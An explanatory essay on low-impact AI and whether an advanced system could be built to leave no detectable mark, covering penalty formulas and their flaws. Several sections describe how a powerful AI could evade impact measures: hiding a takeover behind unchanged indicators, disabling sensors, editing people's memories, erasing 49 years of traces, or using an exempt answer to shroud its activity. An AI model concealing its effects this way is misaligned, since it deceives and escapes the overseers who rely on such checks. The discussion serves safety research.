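# Whether an advanced AI can be built to leave no irreversible or detectable mark on the world

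## What would it mean for a machine to leave the world unchanged?

A low-impact AI is a proposed kind of AI whose objective penalises it for changing the world more than its task requires. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A very capable machine could do enormous damage, so the penalty is meant to give it a reason to finish its task and leave everything else alone. In the strictest version, the machine would change so little that someone examining the world decades later could not tell whether anyone had ever switched it on.

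These researchers have in mind a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and he named this runaway process an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in a 1983 essay that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "human history will have reached a kind of singularity" (quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), he called that creation imminent. A singularity is the point or period at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow or predict. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the singularity as the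 hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement (a system improving its own ability to improve) as the mechanism.

### Why a simple goal becomes dangerous

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from three ordinary instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak machine would carry these out roughly as intended, by improving a production line, sorting messages, or looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful one could also take control of the Earth's resources to mass-produce paperclips, then send out colonisation projects for more material. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. These outcomes don't require malice,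 because each instruction leaves out nearly everything that people care about. That omission is harmless only while the machine is too weak to carry out such plans.

The usual remedy is to add the missing conditions to the instruction. Designers add "and don't kill anyone", then a clause against imprisoning people, then one against making them unhappy or taking away their sense of liberty, and the list has to grow as the machine becomes more powerful. A single clause can also go wrong. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), by the legal philosopher John Danaher, uses the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. Humans come to harm all the time, so a superintelligent robot might decide that the safest course is to put everyone into an artificial coma. A tighter definition of "harm" would rule out the comas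 but leave other gaps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Low impact*, a page on the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, for training a machine to have fewer side effects in general instead of giving it a list of harms to avoid. Such a blacklist permits any harm its drafters did not think of, and its gaps widen whenever the machine gains the ability to affect something new. Deciding which parts of the world matter also requires the whole of human values, which nobody knows how to write down. The idea of having fewer side effects might have a much simpler core, which a machine could perhaps learn from a manageable amount of training. Yudkowsky's test case is the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and doing nothing else. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) explains that research on low impact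 is about the "do nothing else" part of this task.

It is disputed how much simpler it is to specify a small effect than a good one. Danaher worries that the machine's notion of a small effect has to match ours, which is an engineering problem in its own right. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument that illustrates this. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth very slightly, and that over a billion years the nudge will shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. So a measure with no human judgement in it gives absurd answers. Somebody still has to say which kinds of change count, but not which changes are good, and that may make the task simpler.

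### Where the proposal came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this general approach "domesticity". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he suggested motivating a system to act only on a small scale and in a narrow context, for instance as an "oracle" that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already credited him with the term in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a forum post of February 2013. Armstrong had opened the subject the year before with *The mathematics of reduced impact*, in which he sketched several ways to quantify impact and asked whether anyone knew the mathematics to make them rigorous. He wanted to quantify impact because a machine with a small footprint (the sum of its effects outside its task) gives people time to correct their errors.

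Armstrong's 2015 paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein combined the posts into one framework. Yudkowsky's page then collected the objections. He judged that critics had "mostly shot down" Armstrong's suggestions, but he counted even that as progress on a problem nobody had known how to begin. From about 2016, machine-learning researchers studied the same concern under the name "side effects". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends one of the later measures from that work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) applies the concern to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act on computers and services.

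### The objective

Armstrong and Levinstein write the machine's objective as

U = u − μR

U is the total that the machine tries to maximize. The term u measures success at the task, such as the number of paperclips made, messages filtered or cancer cells killed. R is a penalty that grows with the machine's impact on the world, and the factor μ sets the weight of a unit of impact relative to a unit of success. The machine ignores its impact if μ is zero and does nothing if μ is very large.

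R measures how much the actual world differs from an imagined one, called the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on, or more exactly a probability distribution over all the ways such a world might go. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that later work often uses a scenario in which the agent takes no action. The choice matters because, if the baseline were the world as it stood on the machine's first day, a stranger eating dinner would count as a deviation that can't be undone, and the machine would have a reason to stop them.

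A side effect is a change that an AI causes and that its task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate the distinction with a vase and an omelette in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A robot crossing a room by the shortest path would smash a vase, but it could walk around the vase if it took a few seconds longer. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would forbid the omelette. A penalty subtracted from the robot's score can protect the vase and still allow the omelette if it is larger than the value of the few seconds saved but smaller than the value of the omelette.

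The formula gives no protection unless u has an upper limit. In Armstrong's 2012 post, the machine earns credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing for any more. Suppose each clip is worth one point, μ is 1, and the penalties are invented for illustration. A modest plan that makes a thousand clips with a penalty of 5 scores 995. Seizing the world's steelworks, with a penalty of a million, scores −999,000, far worse than the zero for doing nothing. Without the limit, if the steelworks can make a trillion clips, the takeover scores almost a trillion. A larger μ only raises the number of clips at which the takeover becomes the better plan. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u bounded, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach, and they put no upper limit on R.

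Capping u would not be enough without R, however. Arbital's illustration is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron that is already full, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. A machine that assigns a 99.9% probability to having made its thousand clips can still raise its expected score by building more and better instruments to count them. That gain is very small, so even a small penalty for the extra instruments outweighs it.

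The bound was also central to the first public argument about the idea. Under the 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected that a huge penalty over the state of the world would make a machine exert a great deal of power, because it would work to force the world back to the baseline. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that if u runs from 0 to 1, and the machine can always do nothing without penalty, it will never accept a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers would then need only a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plan a penalty smaller than its gain in u. Yudkowsky answered that even a transistor firing differently disturbs the world, and that small disturbances grow into large ones. Any departure from the official "do nothing" action would then bring a huge penalty, so the AI would always choose that action. It could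 still exploit whatever the definition of "nothing" left open, such as the radiation from its circuits, to pursue its other goals.

Physics supports him in one respect, since no act has an impact of exactly zero. Even a twitch of the thumb exerts a minute pull on atoms across the galaxy. R has to exclude nearly all such effects and still count the ones that matter. Christiano proposed defining the penalty in terms of what the AI itself expects, so that effects it cannot foresee are not counted. Armstrong and Levinstein take a similar approach. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but they hold that the breakfast should count as low impact because any trifle could have tipped such an election and nobody could have predicted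 which way this one would tip it.

### Irreversible and noticeable

Leaving no irreversible mark is different from leaving no detectable mark. A change is irreversible if some earlier state can no longer be reached in practice. The qualifier "in practice" is needed because nobody ever puts every particle back where it was.

- **Irreversible and noticeable:** the extinction of the thylacine, Australia's largest marsupial predator. *This is the way the world ends*, a study of invertebrate extinctions in Australia, describes the loss as widely mourned.
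- **Irreversible and unnoticed:** a "dark extinction", the biologists' term for the loss of a species that nobody knew existed.
- **Reversible and noticeable:** a car that an AI has painted pink, to borrow Arbital's example. The owner sees it at once, and a respray puts it right.
- **Reversible and unnoticed:** a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries and closes it again before leaving, which is Naiff and Goel's example, provided that nobody is at home.

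Whether anyone notices a change depends on who looks and when. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* counts 33 genera that died out before scientists had described them, on average about 165 years before. Only genera that left evidence could be counted. A careful test of detectability would therefore measure what an examiner could work out from the surviving evidence, which may be much more or much less than any witness saw at the time.

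For safety, the dark extinction is the worst of the four cases, since nobody can repair the loss and nobody knows to prevent the next one. The pink car does little harm, and it was painted partly so that people would notice. Yudkowsky finds it hard to see why a machine should be penalized at all for effects that people notice, since patients whose cancer has gone ought to find out. Irreversibility and detectability call for different penalties. A reachability measure, which counts the states of the world that have become harder to get back to, would penalize the paint only lightly. The undetectability criterion, under which a later examiner must be unable to tell that the AI ever ran, would penalize the paint heavily and might miss the extinction altogether if no trace of the species survived.

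### Two reasons to go unnoticed

Armstrong and Levinstein want an undetectable machine because they treat the absence of traces as a sign of a small effect. They ask the reader to imagine someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record remains. If we cannot tell whether this person existed, even with a partial description of them and all the evidence available today, then their impact was very low. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because if the Londoner had founded a bank or burned down a street, something would probably be different now, and a historian might find it.

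A large effect can also leave no record if somebody or something hides it. Armstrong raised this possibility in his first post. If designers measured impact by thousands of indicators, such as national incomes or the number of cat pictures people view each minute, an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping every indicator where it would have been anyway. Arbital mentions an AI that edits people's brains so that they do not notice its changes. A commenter on the 2013 post described a smaller case, in which an AI asked for one paperclip builds it and then disables or subverts the sensors, because news of the paperclip would itself alter the future.

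An examiner would find nothing in any of these cases, just as with the Londoner, but the Londoner never had control of the archives. A blank record is good evidence of a small effect only if nothing has tampered with the record or the people who read it, and a superintelligence might be able to tamper with both. A penalty term that measures only traces will give the same score to a system that has done almost nothing, which is a reasonable design goal, and to one that has hidden a great deal, which is among the worst outcomes a designer could bring about.

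## Can "no one could tell it was ever switched on" be written as an objective?

To turn undetectability into a penalty term, a designer has to say exactly what the examiner is trying to find out. Armstrong and Levinstein use Jack the Ripper to warn that the wording matters. Nobody today can tell whether there was a murderer of that name who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but only because the hair count is lost; the murders left plenty of evidence. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem for an AI by comparing two histories that differ in one physical event, the one that switches the AI on.

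### Armstrong's construction of 2013

Armstrong set out the first full version in *Reduced impact AI*, a forum post from November 2013. It tries to make the reasoning behind the Londoner example precise enough for a machine to act on.

The AI starts only if an event X happens, such as an electron travelling down a wire. The wire is slightly noisy, so there is a tiny chance that the electron never arrives (¬X) and the AI stays off. B is the set of background facts about the world before that moment. "The AI existed" then means X and B, and "the AI never existed" means ¬X and B. Because the failure is physically possible, the AI can simulate its consequences like those of any other event. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like, since probabilities conditional on ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X is. Armstrong also forbids the AI to infer from the fact that it is running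 that X must have happened, because that inference would rule out the comparison.

If the AI failed to start, as ¬X supposes, its team would probably just try again, and the world "without" the AI would then contain the same AI a few minutes later. The two histories might therefore look alike however badly the AI behaved. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this problem in a footnote and suggest adapting other methods to make the AI disregard later attempts to start it.

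Armstrong then chooses a slice of the future in which to look for evidence. It covers every point in space 50 years from now and is about a metre thick. Nothing can get from today to a date 60 years away without crossing it. S is all the information in the slice, meaning the position and velocity of every particle, with some noise added. The noise is essential because Armstrong assumes classical physics, in which a good enough calculator could work backwards from a perfect record of the particles and find out whether the electron arrived. He expects a little noise to blur the past enough to prevent this.

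Armstrong's examiner of S is P, a hypothetical, idealised version of the AI's own module for estimating probabilities, with almost unlimited time and memory. Human examiners would be a poor choice because the AI might deceive them, or there might be none left alive. Nobody builds P or collects S. The AI runs a limited module, P′, which estimates what P would conclude, much as a club chess player can see that a grandmaster would win a position without seeing how. P has to be smarter than the AI because otherwise the AI could pass the test by leaving only traces too subtle for P to detect. One commenter suggested that the AI could plant something in S that would corrupt P. Armstrong replied that P is an abstract calculation with no hardware to attack, but agreed that the scheme's security needed more thought.

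The AI also starts in a private room, because if reporters filmed it being switched on, its existence would be on record before it had done anything. It has an hour there before the setup thoroughly overwrites its mind and shakes the room vigorously. The room gives the AI the option of leaving no evidence, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its mere existence. The walls aren't meant to contain the AI, and Armstrong assumes that it can move around and has whatever tools it wants.

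P can now compare how probable the data are under the two histories:

P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)

This is a likelihood ratio. At 1, the data favour neither history, and at 1,000 they are a thousand times more probable if the AI ran. The AI can't calculate the ratio directly, because S lies in the future and depends on what it does. It uses P′ to estimate the average ratio that each possible action a would lead to, and then picks the action that maximizes

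E′(u | a) − λ E′( P(Sᵃ|X,B) / P(Sᵃ|¬X,B) | a )

Here u is the score for the task, between 0 and 1, E′ is an average calculated with P′, and Sᵃ is the slice that results from action a. The weight λ corresponds to μ in U = u − μR, and Armstrong left its value open. He exempted the AI's answer from the penalty by sending it through an output channel. He remarked that without the first term, the formula is just a complicated way of making the AI do nothing.

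### What the average ratio measures

The average ratio turns out to be a familiar statistical quantity. Write p(S) for the probability of some data if the AI ran and q(S) for their probability if it did not. X is almost certain, so the AI is in effect averaging over futures in which it ran, and each ratio p/q gets the weight p:

Σ p(S) × p(S)/q(S) = Σ p(S)²/q(S) = 1 + χ²

The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (2024), a statistics paper about finding a hidden order in match results, defines it as this same sum minus 1. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the average ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if every possible reading of the slice is equally likely with or without the AI.

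A single ratio can still fall below 1. Suppose the slice holds one yes/no reading that comes out "yes" 50% of the time without the AI and 60% of the time with it. A "yes" gives a ratio of 1.2 and a "no" gives 0.8, so a "no" is weak evidence that the AI never ran. But "yes" is more likely when the AI runs, so the average ratio is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. The AI can't improve its score by planting false evidence of its absence, because P takes the AI's behaviour into account. This protection depends on P′ making the same predictions as P. Where P′ is wrong, the AI's estimate of the average can drop below 1, and a maximizer would tend to choose the plans where this happens.

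The choice of futures to average over also matters. If the AI averaged over futures in which it stayed off, each ratio p/q would be weighted by q, so the average would be the sum of q × p/q, which is 1 as long as the AI causes nothing that was impossible without it. The penalty would then be the same for a takeover as for an hour of silence.

An average ratio close to 1 limits how well any examiner can tell the two distributions apart. Statisticians use χ² to prove that nobody can detect a hidden signal, which is what a low-impact designer wants to prove. *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference* (2026) uses the standard bound that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most half the square root of χ². If the average ratio is 1.01, they differ by at most 0.05, so an examiner who starts with even odds will guess correctly at most 52.5%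 of the time, no matter how intelligent it is.

A large average is harder to interpret. *Statistical limits of spiked tensor models* (2016) points out that extremely rare events can dominate χ² and make it grow without limit. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a mark that would otherwise appear with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. That alone adds 100 million to the average ratio, although the examiner would find nothing in 999,999 futures out of a million. Armstrong's ratio shares this weakness with a similar formula described on Arbital, a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. That formula alarmed Yudkowsky because the resulting agent would have spent all its effort on making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even tinier.

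### How much of the evidence does the examiner need?

An examiner with unlimited intelligence and all the data in the slice might detect any AI, however careful, which would make the ratio large for every plan. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, described a way around this that he had worked out with Yudkowsky. The designers ask how much data P needs to detect the AI, rather than whether P can detect it.

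The 2014 version has two computers in similarly shielded rooms. One runs an AI that wants to make paperclips, and the other runs a harmless program that computes the digits of the number e until someone deletes it. Fifty years later, P samples data about the universe at random. If the AI had got out of control, P would soon notice paperclips everywhere, planets short of iron, or light carrying images of factories. The AI counts as low-impact if P would need as much data to reach a ratio of 90 to 1 on whether the AI had run as to reach the same ratio for the harmless program. This comparison allows for the traces that any computer leaves, such as radiation. Armstrong saw that the AI could cheat by finding out whether the other program had run and spreading the news across the universe along with its paperclips, which would make evidence about both equally easy to find. He suggested counting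 only evidence about the program that was not also evidence about the AI, but he left the details open.

Armstrong and Levinstein dropped the second computer. They let P see a randomly chosen share ρ of the data, where ρ runs from 0 to 1, and set R equal to the smallest share for which

E′( P(g^ρ|X,b) / P(g^ρ|¬X,b) ) > 10

Here g^ρ is the sample and b is the background information. They also accept an average above 10 for the inverse ratio, but that average can't exceed 1 when it is taken over futures in which the AI ran. They call the choice of 10 somewhat arbitrary.

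Suppose the slice consists of independent yes/no readings, each 50% likely to be "yes" without the AI. If the AI raises this to 51%, the average ratio for one reading is 0.51²/0.5 + 0.49²/0.5 = 1.0004. Because the readings are independent, their averages multiply, so n readings give 1.0004ⁿ, which passes 10 after about 5,760 readings. If the AI raises it to 60%, a shift ten times larger, the average for one reading is 1.04 and the examiner needs only 59 readings, about a hundredth as many.

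The average ratio can reach 10 while most futures stay below it, because a minority of very incriminating futures pulls the average up. In the yes/no example, the average reaches 10 after 5,760 readings, but the typical ratio is then only about 3.2, and the ratio exceeds 10 in about 22% of futures. *Sharp Detection Threshold for Correlation among Multiple Unlabeled Gaussian Networks* (2025) addresses the same difficulty in a harder problem by excluding the atypical cases. The typical ratio reaches 10 only after some 11,500 readings, so the rule triggers after about half that many, which is the safer error. Real traces are also rarely independent. Ten thousand copies of one newspaper report provide hardly more evidence than one copy, so P may need far more data than the example suggests.

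The formula has a more basic problem, which is that it runs the wrong way. R as printed rises as the AI becomes harder to detect. Suppose the slice holds a million readings:

| "Yes" readings with the AI | Readings needed | R as printed (ρ) | 1 − ρ | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | about 2.3 million | no value | no value | no value |
| 51% | 5,758 | 0.0058 | 0.9942 | 174 |
| 60% | 59 | 0.000059 | 0.99994 | 16,949 |

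If the designers put R into U = u − μR unchanged, the AI that disturbed the world less would get almost a hundred times the other's penalty. They have to reverse the sign, and how they do it matters. With 1 − ρ, both AIs get nearly the maximum penalty, so the penalty for an AI that is already fairly easy to detect barely rises if it becomes much easier to detect. With 1/ρ, the penalty keeps growing, which fits Armstrong and Levinstein's wish for an R with no upper limit. If even the full million readings can't expose an AI, the formula gives no value of R for it, and the designers would have to set its penalty to zero separately.

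### Grouping similar worlds together

The objective cannot simply require the world to be exactly the same with and without the AI, because the electron arrives in one history and not in the other. A complete description of a world, w, either includes a running AI or does not, so P(w|X) or P(w|¬X) must be zero. Adding up the absolute differences between these probabilities over all possible worlds would therefore give 2, the maximum, whether the AI is harmless or conquers the world.

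The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It doesn't help here because it becomes infinite when something possible under one distribution is impossible under the other. The chi-squared divergence has the same problem. Armstrong's ratio avoids it only because it applies to noisy data from 50 years later, which never completely rule out either history. Armstrong and Levinstein mention other divergences that stay finite, but they don't know whether any of them would work.

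Their main remedy is coarse-graining, which they call "twenty billion questions". The designers choose a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all of them belong to the same cell and count as the same world. If V is the list of values that defines a cell, the penalty is

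R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all the cells. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. The definitions can be rough too. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could simply mean the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist. The designers do have to leave out anything tied too closely to X. The AI's own electricity consumption is unsuitable, but that of the whole county is acceptable if the AI's share disappears in the noise.

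As printed, this formula misses almost everything. Suppose there are 100 independent yes/no variables, each 50% likely to be "yes" without the AI. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, each with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI holds ten variables at "yes", the probability of each cell that is still possible rises to 2⁻⁹⁰, so R is about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. Even if the AI controlled 90 variables, R would be only about 0.001. With billions of variables, the penalty would stay close to zero until the AI had fixed nearly all of them. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions might work. In the ten-variable case, adding up the differences over all cells gives nearly 2, and taking the largest change in any single variable gives 0.5.

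Either change would be closer to what Armstrong wanted in 2012. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he compared the variables to security cameras. If camera 5 shows an intruder, a guard shouldn't report that all is well because the other cameras don't. He also wanted to base the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't seize the world and cancel the penalty by putting everything back later.

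Critics under that post doubted that piling up variables was a sound method. One quoted the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. Armstrong replied by relying on the capped task score, which leaves the AI little to gain from cheating. Another objection was that an AI might care about its sensors and not about the world. If designers could make it care about the actual amount of iron in the atmosphere, the critic argued, they would have done much of the work of making it care about human values. Armstrong thought that physics and position were much easier to define than love. That seems right, but defining the amount of iron doesn't by itself make the AI care about it.

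### Does it matter whether the AI ran?

Armstrong and Levinstein's next measure is how useful it is to know about X. Without a powerful AI, it matters more who becomes the next US president than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. Armstrong observed in 2012 that the order would be reversed if a superintelligence were trying to seize the world that year, because nobody would live to see the election. So if an AI has a low impact, you should learn little about anything important from knowing whether it ran.

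To put a number on this, the designers collect a large set of utility functions, which are rules that score possible futures. They also collect a large set of facts that could be true with or without the AI. R is the largest change that X makes to the expected score under any of these functions, given any selection of these facts:

R = max |E(u′|𝒮, X) − E(u′|𝒮, ¬X)|

where u′ is one of the utility functions and 𝒮 is a selection of facts. The functions should cover roughly everything that people might care about, and the AI or another superintelligence could help to choose them. This is easier than deciding what people ought to care about. The designers must exclude any function that directly scores whether the AI ran, and they must put the rest on a common scale, since multiplying a function by a thousand would multiply its contribution to R by a thousand.

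Taking the maximum over facts causes a subtler problem, because it picks out the facts that make an accident decisive. Suppose 𝒮 contains every vote in an election except one, and the others are tied. Anything that sways the last voter then decides the result, so X looks very important even if the AI did something as minor as making breakfast. To avoid this, the designers would have to limit 𝒮 to facts that someone could plausibly know beforehand.

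### The problem of chaos

The breakfast is a small example of a problem with all these measures. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones, so almost anything the AI does will change which hurricanes form next year. A good penalty would exclude these accidental effects but still count a hurricane that the AI deliberately steered into a city.

Armstrong's first post offers a partial solution, in which the AI estimates the probability of an outcome with the AI running and again without it, then subtracts. If the AI knows that it will shift some hurricane but doesn't know where, the chance of a hurricane in any particular town stays the same and the subtraction gives zero. If it instead estimated the difference between the two actual worlds, it would expect a large difference. Naiff and Goel reintroduce this problem by writing the penalty as the expected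 difference between the features of two worlds. When both worlds depend on chance, their outcomes can differ widely even if the odds are identical.

In the 2012 comments, Yudkowsky gave the counterexample of an AI that only answers questions. Someone asks whether a computer program will ever halt, and the AI says yes. Reading the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Realising this, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida itself, in a way that resembles a hurricane as closely as possible.

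Christiano replied that the AI would have no way of knowing about the hurricane. He imagined that a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million small events take place. Changing one event always changes the outcome, but if even one of the others is a coin toss, the probability of a hurricane stays at 50%. With 1,000 other events, each known with 99% confidence, changing one more shifts the probability by about two parts in a billion. If the chance of error on each event is instead one in a million, the same change shifts the probability by 99.8 percentage points. The argument therefore works much better for an AI with ordinary ignorance than for one that can ask what an almost unlimited P would know.

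Some large effects are predictable rather than chaotic. A commenter called Wedrifid imagined that the AI's "yes" completes the proof of a theorem, the theorem leads to new physics, and the physics leads to a new source of energy. A clever AI could foresee all of this, and also that refusing to answer would show the researchers that the question was important. Christiano proposed counting only what happened outside the AI's box during the next hour and letting people read the answer afterwards. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure then added to a one-hour time limit and the destruction of the computer. Christiano conceded that it was just a formal way of saying "stay in the box", and that he had only wanted to answer the argument about butterfly effects.

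Yudkowsky later argued on Arbital that if the AI is going to rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does, it "might as well" have the air end up where it wants. This is a serious problem for a penalty based on how far atoms move, because a deliberate hurricane moves them no further than an accidental one. The problem can also stay hidden during training, when an AI with a simple picture of the world may behave well because it believes that most of its actions affect very little. Once it learns that every action affects everything, all its plans carry the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences its choices.

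Measures based on probability handle this case better. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a hurricane in a given week. If an AI disturbs the weather blindly, the chance stays at 1%, and a hurricane would be no evidence that the AI ran. If the AI steers a hurricane into the city with certainty, the chance rises from 1% to 100%, a ratio of 100, which is well above the threshold of 10. Yudkowsky worried that a penalty on foreseeable effects would allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Each person's risk might barely change while total deaths rose predictably, so the variables being measured would need to include totals to prevent this. Naiff and Goel raise the harder problem that an AI judged by its own predictions has a reason to adopt a picture of the world in which its effects look small.

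The likelihood ratio works worst as a measure of impact when the AI steers something that was already uncertain. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning the close election without the AI. If the AI serves apricots with no idea what they will do, her chance stays at 50% and the ratio stays at 1. If it understands the voter well enough to make her victory certain, the ratio rises only to 1/0.5 = 2, because an examiner would have expected Alice to win half the time anyway. An AI that decided three such elections and left no other trace would reach a ratio of 8, which is below the threshold even for an examiner who read all the data. A coarse-grained penalty could catch this, because the largest change in a single variable would be 0.5. One reader of the 2013 post suggested that an AI could exploit the same weakness more dangerously by slightly changing the odds of which AIs people build next.

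## Can a powerful machine erase its traces, and would it be rewarded for trying?

An AI can bring the likelihood ratio close to 1 by doing very little, or by doing a great deal and then removing the evidence. A designer who relies on a penalty for traces therefore needs to know whether a powerful machine could erase them and whether its objective would reward it for trying.

### Running wild for 49 years

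Armstrong's examiner looks only at a slice of the future 50 years from now. A commenter under *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that an advanced AI could therefore act without restraint for 49 years, then spend the last year returning everything nearby to the state it would otherwise have been in.

Armstrong doubted that any AI could erase its traces well enough to fool an examiner smarter than itself. It would have to move all the material back to where it would have been and reconstruct 49 years of art and engineering. If it had killed people, it would have to create new people, and whole societies, with false memories of a long past. Light that left the Earth at the end of the first year would be 48 light years away by the time the clean-up began, and nothing the AI sent after it could catch up. Mirrors all around the solar system could have stopped the light, but then the AI would have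 to hide the mirrors and account for the material used to make them. The further out it worked, the more effort it would need to remove the traces of its own repairs.

The AI would have a little more freedom than this list suggests. P, the hypothetical examiner, doesn't know exactly what would have happened in those 49 years either, so any ordinary-looking history would be enough. But the invented history would have to be consistent. For example, a novel that supposedly came out in year 20 would have to exist on shelves, in reviews and in people's memories.

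Armstrong suggested making the examiner's data more precise at greater distances from the Earth. Near the Earth, noise would still hide the small traces that even a harmless AI leaves. Far away, a harmless AI should have left almost no trace, while an AI that had got out of control would have sent out decades of light revealing its activity. The commenter worried that the data might be too coarse near the Earth. If they could be off by a metre for a star on the far side of the galaxy, they could be off by much more for a person on Earth, and so could hide changes that matter a great deal to the people who live there.

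The commenter also proposed a second slice at 60 years, so that anything the AI had hidden from the first examination would have to stay hidden for another decade. Armstrong preferred one thick slice covering all ten years, and the commenter agreed that this would also catch a burst of activity that started after year 50 and died away before year 60. Ideally the slice would go on forever, but predictions become too uncertain for that, so the commenter suggested letting the required precision fall over time.

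A more drastic change would be to start the slice an hour after the AI starts, which would leave the AI no unexamined decades. Armstrong was reluctant, because he had chosen 50 years to make sure that no trace of the private room's contents remained. He thought an earlier slice would work if the room had a highly destructive ending, but he had wanted to move away from an earlier design that used clouds of antimatter and a bomb. The choice of date is therefore a trade-off, because the delay that lets a harmless AI's traces fade also gives a dangerous AI time to act and clean up.

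The commenter's best reply used Armstrong's own example, in which a comet is heading for the Earth and the AI has to supply the coordinates at which a laser on the moon should fire. Armstrong exempts this answer, and whatever follows from it, from the penalty. The AI could therefore choose coordinates that break the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth, hiding it from the rest of the universe for 49 years. The examiner compares two worlds in which the laser received the same coordinates, so the cloud would be in both and would not add to the penalty. The AI could then do as it liked under the cloud, with only one planet to restore. Armstrong called this an interesting thought that he would have to consider further.

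The dust cloud defeats the argument from escaped light and makes precise data about distant regions much less useful. The rest of Armstrong's reply still stands, because the slice includes the Earth and P also covers the particles under the cloud. The cloud would also have to radiate the heat it absorbed, so a distant observer could still notice if the planet were giving off far more energy than it should. But the example does show that an exempt answer can be used to hide everything else.

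### Why events leave so many marks

The philosopher David Lewis had used escaping light in a similar argument in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). The paper is about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Lewis tests such a claim by looking at the possible world most like ours in which the "if" part is true. The philosopher Kit Fine had raised a problem with this test. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so Lewis's account seems to imply that there would have been no war.

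Lewis replied that a small miracle, meaning a small violation of the laws of nature, could stop the signal but couldn't put the world back as it was. Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button, and the click would still be on a tape. The wire would be slightly warmer, and Nixon would remember what he had done. Light carrying the image of his finger would already be on its way into space. Removing all of this would take many different miracles in different places. Lewis concluded that an event usually leaves many separate sets of traces, each enough to establish that it took place. For each set, he held, "there is no lawful way for the combination to have come about" without the event. An AI can't violate the laws of nature, so it would have to remove each trace by ordinary means, and every removal leaves traces of its own.

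Adam Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argued that Lewis had claimed too much. In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. By 8:05 the egg has cooked, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has videotaped it. Elga assumes deterministic laws of nature, under which the exact state of the world at 8:05 fixes everything before and after it.

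If you trace the motion of every particle backwards from 8:05, you see the egg uncook. Vibrations in the pan and waves in the air close in on it from all sides and throw it back up into its shell. This takes such exact coordination that it fails if you first move just a few molecules in the pan. Those molecules hit their neighbours at slightly different angles, the disturbance spreads into the air, and the waves never form. The egg then stays in the pan, and as you go further back, it cools and eventually rots.

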